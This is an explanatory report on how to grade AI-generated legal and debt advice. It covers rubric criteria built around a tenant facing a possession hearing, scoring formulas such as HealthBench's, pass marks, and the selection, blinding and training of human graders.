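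The test also measures an answer against the person's stated goal, but people in trouble often ask too narrow a question. The researchers therefore separately score whether the reply recognises the hard fact in the situation and takes it into account. In legal and debt advice, that second score may well be the more useful one.

### Ten criteria for a tenant with a hearing in nine days

Suppose a tenant writes: "I rent a flat in Derby. I'm behind with the rent and I owe £4,000 on a credit card. There's a court hearing about the flat in nine days. Which one should I pay first?"

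The answer is the rent, but the hearing matters more than it may seem from the question. If a private tenant in England owed at least three months' rent both when the landlord gave notice and on the day of the hearing, the landlord can use a ground on which the judge must order possession. The threshold is still two months for notices given before 1 May 2026. A tenant slightly over the threshold may therefore be able to defeat that ground by paying part of the arrears in the next nine days. The landlord can usually use other grounds, but on those the judge can consider the tenant's circumstances. For most council tenants, the judge can do this anyway.

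The first eight criteria below are things the reply should do, and the last two are faults.

| | Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the tenant to attend the hearing | The judge can order possession in their absence |
| 2 | Puts the rent ahead of the credit card | This answers the question |
| 3 | Explains that rent arrears could cost them their home | Otherwise they may pay whichever creditor rings most often |
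| 4 | Asks how much rent they owe, or says that the amount may decide whether the judge has a choice | It could change what they should do this week |
| 5 | Tells them how to get free legal help before the hearing or at court | Tenants facing possession proceedings can get both, whatever their income |
| 6 | Tells them to return the defence form, or to prepare what they will say to the judge | The form is due 14 days after the papers arrive, but a tenant who misses that date can still speak at the hearing |
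| 7 | Suggests offering the normal rent plus an affordable amount towards the arrears | A realistic offer may persuade a judge who has a choice |
| 8 | Gives a way to handle the card for now, such as asking for lower payments | The card debt won't go away while they deal with the rent |
| 9 | *Fault:* says or implies that a payment or a deal with the landlord makes the hearing unnecessary | The hearing goes ahead unless the court confirms otherwise |
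| 10 | *Fault:* tells them to move out before the hearing | They don't have to, and leaving early can damage a later request to the council for housing |

An earlier draft might have counted advice to borrow money for the rent as a third fault. Borrowing is usually bad advice for someone already in debt, but a few hundred pounds from a relative could bring the arrears below the threshold and give the judge a choice, so a blanket ban would punish a defensible answer. Criterion 4 doesn't require the reply to state the threshold, because the figure depends on the kind of tenancy and the date of the notice, which the tenant hasn't mentioned. A reply that confidently gives the wrong figure would fall under the general item for other harmful statements, which applies to every case.

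Two imaginary replies show how the list works. The first says to pay the rent first because the tenant could lose their home, to offer the landlord the usual rent plus £40 a month, and to ask the card company to accept less, but it doesn't mention the hearing. The second says to go to the hearing whatever happens, to ring a free housing lawyer today, and to pay the rent before the card, and it asks how much rent the tenant owes. Each reply meets four of the first eight criteria and avoids both faults, so a simple count gives both six out of ten, although a housing adviser would clearly prefer the second.

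## Turning criteria into a score

The two imaginary replies to the tenant in Derby tied because a simple count gives every criterion equal weight. An evaluator can instead give important criteria more points and subtract points for faults, or fail any answer that contains a grave error. An evaluator can also ask an expert for an overall rating, or skip scores and ask which of two answers is better. The choice of method can change which system ranks higher.

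### Counting and weighting

The share of criteria met is the easiest score to explain, because there are no weights to justify and anyone can check the arithmetic. It works well if the criteria matter about equally, but in advice they seldom do. It can also give an answer credit just for avoiding faults. A blank reply to the tenant would score 20%, because it contains neither of the two faults on the list.

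If telling the tenant to attend the hearing is worth ten points and each of the other nine criteria is worth five, the reply that mentions the hearing scores 64% and the other scores 55%, which is the right order. But a third reply might meet every criterion except the hearing. It puts the rent first, asks about the arrears, gives the number of a free housing lawyer and tells the tenant to return the defence form. This reply scores 90% when all criteria count equally and 82% (45 of 55 points) with the weights, still far above the 64% for the reply that tells the tenant to go to court. To reverse that order, the hearing would have to be worth more than 20 points, over four times as much as any other criterion.

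Setting weights also requires more precision than experts probably have, since few could defend giving a criterion seven points instead of six. Akyürek and colleagues had their experts first choose one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level. A criterion gets 8 to 10 points if an answer that misses it doesn't adequately address the question, and 1 to 3 if it is an optional extra.

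Some criteria don't apply to every good answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, gives the example of an exam question with four points for a first step and six for a second step that some correct answers never reach. Dividing the points earned by ten penalises those answers, while dividing by four lets a short answer earn full marks. The same problem arises when a debt adviser reasonably recommends insolvency and the rubric has six points for a repayment plan. Nagl proposes a separate set of criteria for each defensible route, weighted so that equally good work earns equal credit.

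### HealthBench's formula

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health advice, and several legal tests have copied its scoring. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, it has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written with 262 physicians. Each criterion carries up to 10 points if it describes something desirable and down to −10 if it describes a fault. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation:

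score for one answer = (points for desirable things done − points for faults committed) ÷ (all the points available for desirable things)

The guide's worked example concerns a woman with diabetes who is nervous about starting insulin. Four desirable criteria, such as explaining how to monitor her safety, are worth 22 points in total. An answer loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. An answer that meets all four criteria and has neither fault scores 22/22, or 100%. One that meets all four but invents clinical information scores 14/22, or 64%. One that explains why she needs insulin (5 points), meets no other criterion, and invents clinical information scores −3/22, or −14%.

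HealthBench weights every conversation equally, includes negative scores in the average, and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. This is sensible because a harmful answer then lowers the average more than a useless one does. *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the upper throat, limits each answer's score to between 0 and 10 points, so a dangerous answer can't score below a blank one.

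The HealthBench formula gives no points for avoiding a fault, so the tenant's third reply gets 35 of 45 points, or 78%, instead of 82%. The formula cannot score a group of criteria that contains only faults, because there are no positive points to divide by. For category scores, Akyürek and colleagues instead place each answer on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. If each fault subtracts five points, the third reply again scores 82% on this scale.

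A score also depends on whether the rubric deducts points for leaving something out or awards points for including it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) lists some of the criteria for a HealthBench question about neck pain from using a phone. An answer gets 9 points for instructions on easing the strain and 6 for advice to text less. It loses 5 if it doesn't advise seeking professional help if symptoms such as tingling get worse. On these three criteria alone, an answer that lacks only the advice to seek help scores 10/15, or 67%. If including that advice earned 5 points instead, the same answer would score 15/20, or 75%.

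However, a fixed penalty cannot keep a dangerous answer from scoring well if enough points are available elsewhere. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) points out, HealthBench sets no minimum, so an answer's strengths can make up for its faults. In *NPCBench*, a major error takes away two points out of ten, so an otherwise perfect answer still gets 80%. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, gives 6 points for passing one safety criterion and takes away 5 for failing it, but takes away at most 1 for a formatting criterion. This weighting is meant to keep neat but dangerous answers from scoring well. In the tenant's case, adding HealthBench's maximum penalty of ten points for never mentioning the hearing would lower the third reply's score to 56%, the same score the formula gives the shorter reply that does mention it.

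### The worst of several answers

HealthBench also has a measure called worst-at-*k*, the expected lowest score among *k* answers to the same question. If four answers to the tenant score 90, 85, 80 and 30, their average is 71. Worst-at-2 is 56, the average of the lower score in each of the six possible pairs, and worst-at-4 is 30. Worst-at-*k* estimates how well the system serves the unluckiest of *k* people who ask the same thing.

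*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower than usual scores. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 cases and found that the worst of the ten scored about a third below the ordinary score for one model and two-thirds below for two others. All these models are now old, but the measure remains useful because two systems with the same average can differ greatly in how badly they sometimes fail.

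Worst-at-*k* never rises as *k* grows, so scores are comparable only for the same *k*. It is also sensitive to grading errors, since the lowest of ten scores may belong to a good answer that the grader misread. Someone should reread the lowest-scoring answers before the score is published.

For pass-or-fail marking, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports both the share of cases that a system gets right on every attempt and the share in which all attempts gave the same verdict, right or wrong. If the first share is low and the second is high, the system keeps getting the same cases wrong.

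### What later versions changed

Long answers have more chances to meet criteria, so a system can raise its score by writing more. OpenAI began to correct for this in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the original HealthBench, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. OpenAI estimated the rate by running several of its own models at different levels of wordiness.

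The correction reversed the order of two models. Before it, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1; after it, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. GPT-5.1's answers were longer, averaging 4,222 characters compared with 2,904 for GPT-5.

Correcting for length makes sense for advice too, because a frightened client may not finish a long reply. But a linear correction rewards very short replies. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the rate is 3.92 points per 500 characters, so a blank reply would start with almost 16 points unless the rule has a lower limit. The rate is also based on OpenAI's models, so it may not suit other companies'. OpenAI reports the uncorrected score and average length beside each corrected score, and other evaluators should do the same.

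The other change is a new set of questions, HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians in their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) recommended it for measuring further progress because the original was approaching a "noise ceiling", the point beyond which score differences between the best models mean little. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had corrected scores of 57.7 and 57.0 on the original, but 46.2 and 60.5 on the Professional version. The flat scores on the original could also mean that advice to the public had stopped improving. OpenAI's better argument is that gains on the Professional version predicted gains on its other internal tests, but outsiders can't check that. An evaluator who switches to professionals' questions because they separate the models better is no longer measuring advice to the public.

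### When one error decides the result

The alternative to a large penalty is a rule that fails any answer with a grave error, whatever else it gets right. In the tenant's case, the rule might fail any answer that misses an urgent deadline. The third reply then has four different results.

| Scoring rule | Result | What a buyer or regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 90% | The reply covers almost everything on the list, but the gap could be trivial or disastrous |
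| Ten points for the hearing, five for each other criterion | 82% | The reply missed something that the people who set the weights thought important |
| HealthBench formula with the same weights | 78% | The same, without credit for avoiding faults |
| Fail for missing an urgent deadline | Fail | Someone who relied on this reply could lose their home |

The percentages are more useful to a developer, who wants to know how much of the expected advice the system gave, and to a buyer choosing between systems that are all safe. A regulator needs to know how often a system fails people badly. Suppose one system averages 88% and fails 6% of its clients, while another averages 81% and fails 1%. Among 10,000 clients, the first fails 500 more people despite its higher average. The legal aid scheme does not use averages, for much the same reason. Buyers should ask for both figures and for the wording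 of the rule that defines a failure, because "missed an urgent deadline" could refer to anything from a court hearing to the last day for a discount.

A milder version is to cap the score of an answer with a grave error at, for example, 40%, which still distinguishes between poor answers. But a capped score can have little effect on an average across many answers. If 19 answers score 90% and one is capped at 40%, the average is 87.5%.

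Rules for automatic failure work only if they are few. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes another medical test, PhysicianBench, in which a system passes a case only by passing every checkpoint. Under that rule, with 20 criteria, a system that meets each one 97% of the time, independently, would pass only 54% of cases (0.97²⁰), and many of its failures would be over minor points. Automatic failure also makes graders' mistakes matter more. If 2% of answers contain a grave error and graders wrongly fail 2% of the sound answers, about half of all failures are mistakes, so a second person should check each failure.

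The evaluator should define grave errors before marking begins. Nagl reports that law examiners disagree about which errors should fail a script on their own. Nagl also describes a Polish study in which a model graded on points alone. The model had an exam committee's criteria and the correct analysis, and gave three draft judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. Nobody has tested whether a rule on such errors would have corrected the model's marks.

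An expert's overall rating can also catch a disastrous error that nobody thought to list, or parts of an answer that don't work together, such as rent and credit card payments that are each sensible but together exceed the tenant's income. But, as in legal aid, the rating doesn't show the expert's reasoning. Nagl suggests a compromise for exams, in which the grader may award up to a tenth of the points for overall qualities, such as a sound solution that the criteria don't cover, but must give a written reason. For advice, it is simpler to record the overall rating beside the score.

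### Grading harm before anyone has acted

The MaPS scheme distinguishes failures that caused a loss from those that didn't. A chatbot test usually has no client who could lose anything, so graders can judge only the harm an answer would be likely to cause.

They can do this by writing down what a person in the client's position would probably do after reading the answer, and what would happen as a result. If a grader can't describe a believable way for the answer to lead to the harm, the error probably isn't grave. It helps to compare the third reply with one that has the first fault on the tenant's list.

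| | Never mentions the hearing | Says that a payment makes the hearing unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| What might the tenant do? | Stay at home, or go anyway because the court's letter gives the date | Pay and stay at home |
| How likely is harm? | Possible | Likely |
| How serious would it be? | The tenant could lose their home | The same |
| Could someone put it right? | Sometimes, if the tenant applies to the court quickly | The same |

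Graders should record likelihood and severity separately. A single "harm score" of 6 could mean a probable small loss or an unlikely eviction, which need different responses. The six levels used by Akyürek and colleagues partly mix the two, since the worst level covers errors that make an answer either invalid or harmful. Severity is easier to judge, because housing lawyers know what a possession order does to a family. Likelihood depends on how people react to advice, which graders mostly have to guess. With separate records, anyone who later finds out what real users did can correct those guesses without regrading everything.

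Graders should consider a range of clients. If a chatbot's reply to tenants with a court date leaves something out, most might still go to court, but those who have stopped opening their letters might not. If the omission would keep one tenant in 20 at home, giving that reply to 1,000 tenants puts 50 homes at risk. But graders shouldn't count an answer as harmful because of a fact about the client that no reasonable question would have brought out.

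### Comparing answers in pairs

Graders can compare two answers and pick the better one instead of scoring each. OpenAI's GDPval does this with tasks from many occupations, including law. Experts compare an AI system's work with a human professional's on the same task, without knowing which is which. The result is the share of tasks on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, which a buyer can understand without seeing a rubric.

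*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on comparing answers in pairs in law. For 30 tasks typical of large law firms, a model was told to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on traits such as depth and precision. Then 51 practising attorneys judged the answers. For each task, an attorney either scored three answers against an expert's rubric or compared such answers in pairs.

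| | Pairs | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended order, after pooling all judgements on a task (1 = same order, 0 = no relation) | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the answer meant to be better (chance = 50%) | 67% | 54% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

One attorney's choice between two answers was wrong a third of the time, despite the apparently lopsided result in the first row. The ranking was still nearly right because pooling many judgements cancels much of the error. An evaluator who can collect only one comparison per pair probably won't get close to 0.91.

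Length explains part of the result, because the better answers were usually longer and readers often prefer longer answers. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues had the weaker answer rewritten to reverse which answer was longer. They estimate that about two-thirds of the attorneys' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. If that applies to the whole study, attorneys would have picked the better answer about 56% of the time for reasons other than length. The researchers point out that good legal work may need to be longer, so not all of the length effect is bias.

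The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to this task. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria, the better and worse answers earned the same points. Nagl adds that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers, and that the instructions made the answers better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are better at detecting those differences. The study is good evidence that experts can rank answers quickly by comparing them, but weaker evidence against well-made rubrics.

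Pairwise comparisons can show which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good enough. If two replies to the tenant both ignore the hearing, an expert can still say which is better written, but a tenant who relies on that reply could still lose their home. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into a ranking, has the same limitation. It gives each system a strength, and the chance that system A beats system B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. Strengths of 3 and 1 give A a 75% chance, and so do 0.3 and 0.1, because the comparisons determine only the ratio. Two excellent systems can therefore have the same ratio as two terrible ones.

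One remedy is to include an answer that practitioners have already agreed is minimally competent, and to measure how often each system beats it. The human work in GDPval plays a similar role, provided the human did the task well. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested comparisons that include such an answer and also have the grader give a reason for each criterion.

### Where to set the pass mark

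A pass mark needs a standard, such as minimum competence (whether the answer would be good enough for a client) or excellence (how close it comes to the best possible advice). Akyürek and colleagues wrote their criteria to cover every aspect of a perfect response. An answer that scores 50% on them may contain everything essential but few of the extras, so the score doesn't mean that half the advice was wrong.

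HealthBench shows how far the two standards can diverge. Inspect Evals lists a score of 13% for physicians who wrote their answers without AI. They were probably writing short replies, and the test rewards long ones. In *WHBench*, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A pass mark of 50% on HealthBench would fail these doctors, though they were surely competent to advise patients.

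A round-number pass mark, such as the 80% target that MaPS began with, has a related weakness, because adding a few easy criteria raises every score. Professional examiners have better methods. In one, often called the Angoff method, practitioners imagine 100 barely competent advisers and estimate how many would meet each criterion. For the tenant, they might estimate that 95 would mention the hearing, 95 would put the rent first and 90 would explain the risk to the home. They might expect 80 to give a source of free legal help, 60 to meet each of the criteria on the arrears, the defence and the offer to the landlord, and 50 to deal with the card. On these estimates, a barely competent adviser would meet an average of 5.9 of the eight desirable criteria, so the pass mark for this question is 74%, and it would be lower for a harder question.

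In the other method, practitioners rate real answers as clear passes, clear fails or borderline, and the pass mark is the typical score of the borderline group. This is safer for AI advice because the practitioners judge actual text instead of imagining an adviser. But it needs enough borderline answers, and strong systems may produce few. With either method, a small marking error can decide whether an answer near the pass mark passes. As Nagl points out, a grader who is always three points too generous leaves a ranking unchanged but passes answers that should fail.

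The third reply to the tenant meets seven of the eight desirable criteria, or 88%, and would easily clear a pass mark of 74%. A pass mark therefore needs to be paired with a rule on grave errors. The same rubric can then serve both standards if the experts mark a few criteria as essential. If the essentials for this tenant are attending the hearing, putting the rent first and avoiding both faults, the short reply that scored 64% is competent but could be improved, while the reply that scored 82% fails.

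## Choosing and training human graders

Most evaluations need more than one kind of grader. For example, a rule that fails any reply that ignores a tenant's hearing works only if the grader notices the omission. A housing lawyer would notice at once, but the tenant might not, since someone who knew how much the hearing mattered would probably have asked about it. The tenant is the better judge, though, of whether the reply made sense.

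### Who can judge what

| Grader | Can usually judge | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist practitioner | Whether the law and tactics are right, and what the advice left out | Wording that is obvious to a lawyer and baffling to a client |
| General practitioner | Whether the advice meets criteria that a specialist wrote for the case | Recent changes and local practice in the field |
| Adviser without a legal qualification | Most things in their own field, especially what clients will actually do | Points from other fields, and later stages of a court case |
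| Client or other lay person | Whether they understood the advice and could follow it | Legal errors and missing options |

Experience in the field seems to matter more than a legal qualification. Moorhead and colleagues describe earlier research on tribunals in which specialist lay agencies helped clients most in welfare cases, while lawyers helped most in employment cases. They also cite a study in which non-lawyers who specialised in one kind of hearing did better than lawyers who didn't. This research measured how well people represented clients, not how well they graded advice, but someone who has negotiated with creditors for ten years will surely spot a bad repayment offer more reliably than a solicitor who mostly handles house sales.

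General legal training may not be enough for graders to make overall judgements. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, barely above the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. It is much easier for graders to check for specific content, such as whether a reply mentions a court form.

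A grader's profession can also affect the marks. *Peer review of the quality of care*, a study of medical reviewers, found a systematic bias in ratings of patients' treatment that depended on whether the reviewer was a physician or a nurse practitioner. If solicitors and debt advisers both grade debt advice, each answer should have one grader from each group, so that no system is graded only by the stricter profession.

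### How the Legal Aid Agency chooses reviewers

The Legal Aid Agency's *2027 Peer Reviewer Contract* (2026) is open only to people who work for a legal aid provider and meet the agency's standard for supervising others in the field they review. Older rules described by the Legal Action Group also required reviewers to have 1,500 hours of experience in the field after qualifying.

Reviewers must do good work themselves. The agency has a random sample of 15 of each reviewer's own case files reviewed, and can end the reviewer's contract if the result is worse than a 2. It repeats this check every three years, and whenever the reviewer's firm gets a 3 or worse.

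This keeps out people who might pass mediocre work because it resembles their own. But good lawyers aren't always good at marking, so new reviewers must also attend training and complete up to two mock reviews to the agency's satisfaction. The agency then expects them to work at least 24 days a year, enough for about 12 reviews. Regular work makes it easier to tell whether a reviewer is unusually harsh, which was difficult when some had done only one review.

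The Legal Aid Agency's conflict-of-interest rules exclude reviewers who have worked for the provider or acted against it, who have recently taken over several of its cases, or whose partner, close relative or close friend has worked there. Reviewers can assess a provider in their own region only if both sides consent.

For AI advice, evaluators should reverse the region rule and choose graders from the client's area. These graders know the local court and council, and they compete with the chatbot no more than graders from elsewhere do. People who hold shares in the developer or work for a rival shouldn't grade. Many practitioners may also fear losing clients to AI, and evaluators can't exclude them all, which is one reason to hide from graders where each answer came from.

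### Seven reviewers from 170 applicants

For the legal aid pilot of 1997 to 1999, Moorhead and colleagues set applicants a written exercise, interviewed a shortlist and appointed seven of the 170 applicants as graders. All seven were solicitors, although one of the study's main questions was whether non-lawyers do as well as solicitors. The researchers reasoned that only solicitors had standard training and accreditation against which to check an applicant's expertise. To be fair to both groups, they looked for solicitors who had worked in both private practice and the not-for-profit sector.

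The reviewers could see whose files they were marking and may have preferred work done in a solicitor's way. However, they rated the non-lawyers' files higher, so a bias towards solicitors would mean the true gap was even wider. If they had rated the solicitors' files higher, the researchers could not have told whether the solicitors were better or the reviewers were biased.

An evaluator who compares chatbots with lawyers runs the same risk if all the graders are lawyers. It would be better to include experienced advisers without a legal qualification and to use a marking test to select all the graders. Applicants could mark ten answers, some with serious faults that specialists have already agreed on. Those who miss the faults shouldn't be graders, whatever their qualifications.

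### How lay people judge advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked people in the UK to rate, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on legal advice. The advice answered 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property. Each person read nine answers from GPT-4o and nine from lawyers.

| | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
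| Source hidden, repeated with 78 new people | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People preferred the AI advice when they didn't know the source, but showed no significant preference when they did. A preference for longer answers can't explain this result, because the lawyers' answers were longer (170 words on average, against 124 for the AI). The AI's language was more complex, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

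Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, but one of their examples shows why a lay grader might miss an error. A man's father has a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The AI accepts this name and explains what the section supposedly forbids. The lawyer works out that the ticket probably refers to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking local traffic orders. The AI's answer sounds just as authoritative as the lawyer's to a reader who doesn't know the Act.

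*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examines AI advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. Experts found 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. In eight answers about spyware on a phone, for example, a model recommended a VPN, which doesn't remove spyware. The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate how easily they could act on the advice, but these ratings did not distinguish the answers that experts considered perfect from the flawed ones.

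These people did notice other problems. Some found the answers "overwhelmingly long" or said they couldn't afford the suggested steps. Some also worried that a step might provoke the abuser, a danger they knew from experience. Evaluators should therefore ask clients what they would do next, what might stop them and what they didn't understand. A quality mark out of ten mostly measures how convincing clients find the advice.

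Outside experiments, few people seem to check the advice they get. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit users who took AI legal advice. A minority compared several models, and some asked other users before acting. The researchers conclude that people act on such advice because it looks like a lawyer's and reassures them. Most of the lay people interviewed for *Law at Your Fingertips* (2026), a study of legal videos in China, said they had never noticed a problem with the quality of the information.

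Even a stated willingness to act may not predict behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a charitable donation with an AI or a human adviser. They preferred the AI's advice, but the amounts given did not differ among people advised by the AI, people advised by a human and people who got no advice.

Before relying on lay graders, an evaluator can find out what they miss by comparing their judgments with those of experts. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), 94 American adults judged AI replies to people seeking emotional support, and clinically trained coders judged many of the same replies. The comparison shows how often a majority of lay people spots a feature that two experts confirmed, and how often that majority sees a feature that isn't there. The same method would show whether lay graders notice when legal advice leaves out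 a deadline.

### What to hide from graders

Graders should not know whether an answer came from a person or an AI, or which AI wrote it. In the experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, people who saw the source rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than people who didn't, but rated the AI's advice only 0.19 points higher. The two groups were different people, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, if showing the source raises one side's ratings more than the other's, it can easily hide a small real difference in quality.

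Hiding an answer's source from graders takes some editing. Schneiders and colleagues removed opening words such as "As a lawyer" from three of the AI's answers before asking people to guess who wrote each one. They also cut passages where a lawyer repeated the facts of the case, after checking with legal experts that the meaning stayed the same. An evaluator should put all answers in the same typeface and layout, but leave the advice itself alone. If an editor shortens a rambling answer, its grade will partly reflect the editing.

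Graders may still guess the source. If shown one answer by a lawyer and one by the AI, people in the experiment would have picked out the lawyer's 59% of the time, and practitioners might do better. Graders can record their guess after marking each answer, and the evaluator can then check whether the results hold among those who guessed wrong. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), even people who correctly distinguished AI answers from therapists' answers rated the AI answers higher, so recognising the source did not explain the preference.

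Blinding is sometimes impractical. Moorhead and colleagues would have had to remove identifying details from the letters in a very large number of files, so they relied instead on selecting and training reviewers and on double marking, and allowed for differences between reviewers in the analysis. Blinding is rarely this difficult with short chatbot transcripts.

Graders should also not see each other's marks until they have recorded their own. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), four specialist attorneys reviewed chatbot transcripts alongside the researchers' marks and said whether the researchers had applied the rubric correctly. This is a sensible way to find faults in a rubric, but the attorneys' agreement with marks they could already see is weak evidence that they would have given the same marks themselves.

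The third thing to hide from graders is what happened to the client. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases where something had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. According to an official summary of the trial, the anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the outcome was severe.

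Legal aid reviewers are exposed to hindsight bias because they read closed files, which normally show how the case ended. Most chatbot tests have no outcome to hide, but the problem arises when an evaluator takes conversations from complaints or news reports, such as one with a tenant who later lost their home. Warning graders about hindsight does little good, so the evaluator should remove the ending before graders read the case. Someone else can record the outcome separately so that the evaluator can later check whether highly graded advice leads to better results.

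### Training, from joint marking to hidden repeats

Moorhead and colleagues trained their reviewers for two days. Specialists from private practice and the voluntary sector who were not going to review files also took part. The group tried out the criteria on anonymised files, first marking together and then alone, until the marks were acceptably consistent. During the study, a second reviewer marked about a quarter of the files. Reviewers typically marked one provider's files in the morning and, later that day, re-marked files from another provider that a colleague had marked.

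A similar course for graders of AI advice could go like this:

1. The graders mark three or four answers together and explain each mark aloud. This soon shows whether they read the criteria in the same way.
2. Each grader marks the same ten new answers alone, with a short reason for every mark.
3. They compare marks and reasons, and the organiser rewrites any criterion that they understood differently.
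4. Each grader marks another ten answers alone. Some contain planted faults, such as a wrong deadline. Anyone who misses several of these gets more practice or leaves the panel.
5. Real marking begins, with a second grader for at least a quarter of the answers. Graders don't know which ones.
6. A few answers that a grader has already marked come back some weeks later, mixed in with new ones.

Graders should give reasons even when their marks match. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who gave an answer the same score still gave different reasons for the score. Two graders may both fail an answer, one for a wrong deadline and the other for its tone, and only the first reason would matter to a court.

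The hidden repeats show whether a grader's standards have changed. If a grader gives six repeated answers an average of 70 in March and 62 in April, the grader has probably become stricter. The organiser should also mix the systems' answers in random order, because otherwise the stricter marking would lower the scores of only the system marked last. A grader may remember a striking answer, so ordinary ones make better repeats.

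### Why discussion can mislead

Graders who disagree usually want to discuss their ratings. In an experiment on the effect of such discussion, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious complications. They first rated the quality of care on their own, then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again. The figures below are reliabilities, where 1 would mean that the rating depends only on the record and 0 that it does not depend on the record at all.

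| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of care, within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care, between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whether care caused the complication, within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the complication, between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Discussing a record made partners agree much more with each other but hardly any more with other pairs. Suppose one pair of housing lawyers decides that a reply doesn't have to mention the hearing if it gives the number of a free lawyer, and another pair decides that it does. The partners in each pair now agree perfectly, but the reply's mark depends entirely on which pair grades it. Even before they discussed a record, partners agreed more with each other than with other pairs, probably because working together had taught them each other's habits.

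Calibration meetings like those in the MaPS scheme may have the same effect. The experiment tested discussion between two reviewers, but a meeting that produces written rules for the whole panel may well do better. The organiser can test this by giving the new rules to graders who weren't at the meeting and checking whether their marks also move closer together.

Meetings between graders are still useful for correcting plain mistakes, such as an overlooked sentence, and for finding vague criteria. The evaluator should keep the original marks and use them to report reliability. Graders should also change partners often. To get a more accurate score for one answer, adding a third independent grader probably helps more than having the first two argue for an hour.

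### What grading costs

The Legal Aid Agency allows 14 hours for a 12-file review, including 3.5 hours for writing the report. At its rate of £58.93 an hour, those hours cost £825, or £69 per file. A senior reviewer's check normally adds no more than an hour. The full cost is higher. Providers that fail have to repay the cost of the review, which the Legal Action Group put at about £1,400 under older rules.

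Writing criteria can cost more than marking. Before any AI answers were marked, Chen and colleagues paid each of the three experts on a LexRubric question between $44.10 and $73.50, depending on its difficulty. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* offered its four attorneys $100 each. There were ten transcripts for each area of law, and the attorneys also had to read two court cases and the rubrics. People who accept such a fee are probably doing the researchers a favour, and it would be hard to recruit enough of them for a large evaluation.

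In a small evaluation, training can be the largest expense. Suppose two graders each mark the same 60 answers, at 20 minutes an answer. That takes 40 hours in total and costs £2,357 at the legal aid rate. Training both for two days costs £1,648. If six graders share the same marking, their training costs £4,944, about twice as much as the marking. But with only two graders, one unusually harsh person affects every average. A panel of three or four is a reasonable compromise, and it costs less per answer if the same people return for the next evaluation.

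### When the system knows more than the grader

A specialist in English housing law may have to mark an answer that also covers immigration, tax and a pension, and the AI system may give better advice on those three subjects than the specialist could. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), people rated a human expert's advice on a consumer complaint below the advice of every AI model tested. When a grader marks such a strong system's advice as incorrect, the mistake may be the grader's. For example, one expert's rubric had the wrong figures for Intel.

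Graders who don't know a subject well enough to judge an answer tend to reward the wrong things. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* gave credit to dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. The density also hid contradictions and factual errors.

A grader can check a rule without already knowing it. If an answer says that a form is due within 14 days, the grader can look up the deadline in the court's guidance. For a long answer, the grader should check every statement the client would act on, then a few of the others at random. This takes longer than reading for an impression, so the evaluator has to allow time for it. If the source contradicts the rubric, the rubric may be wrong, and a specialist should decide which is right before any answer loses marks.

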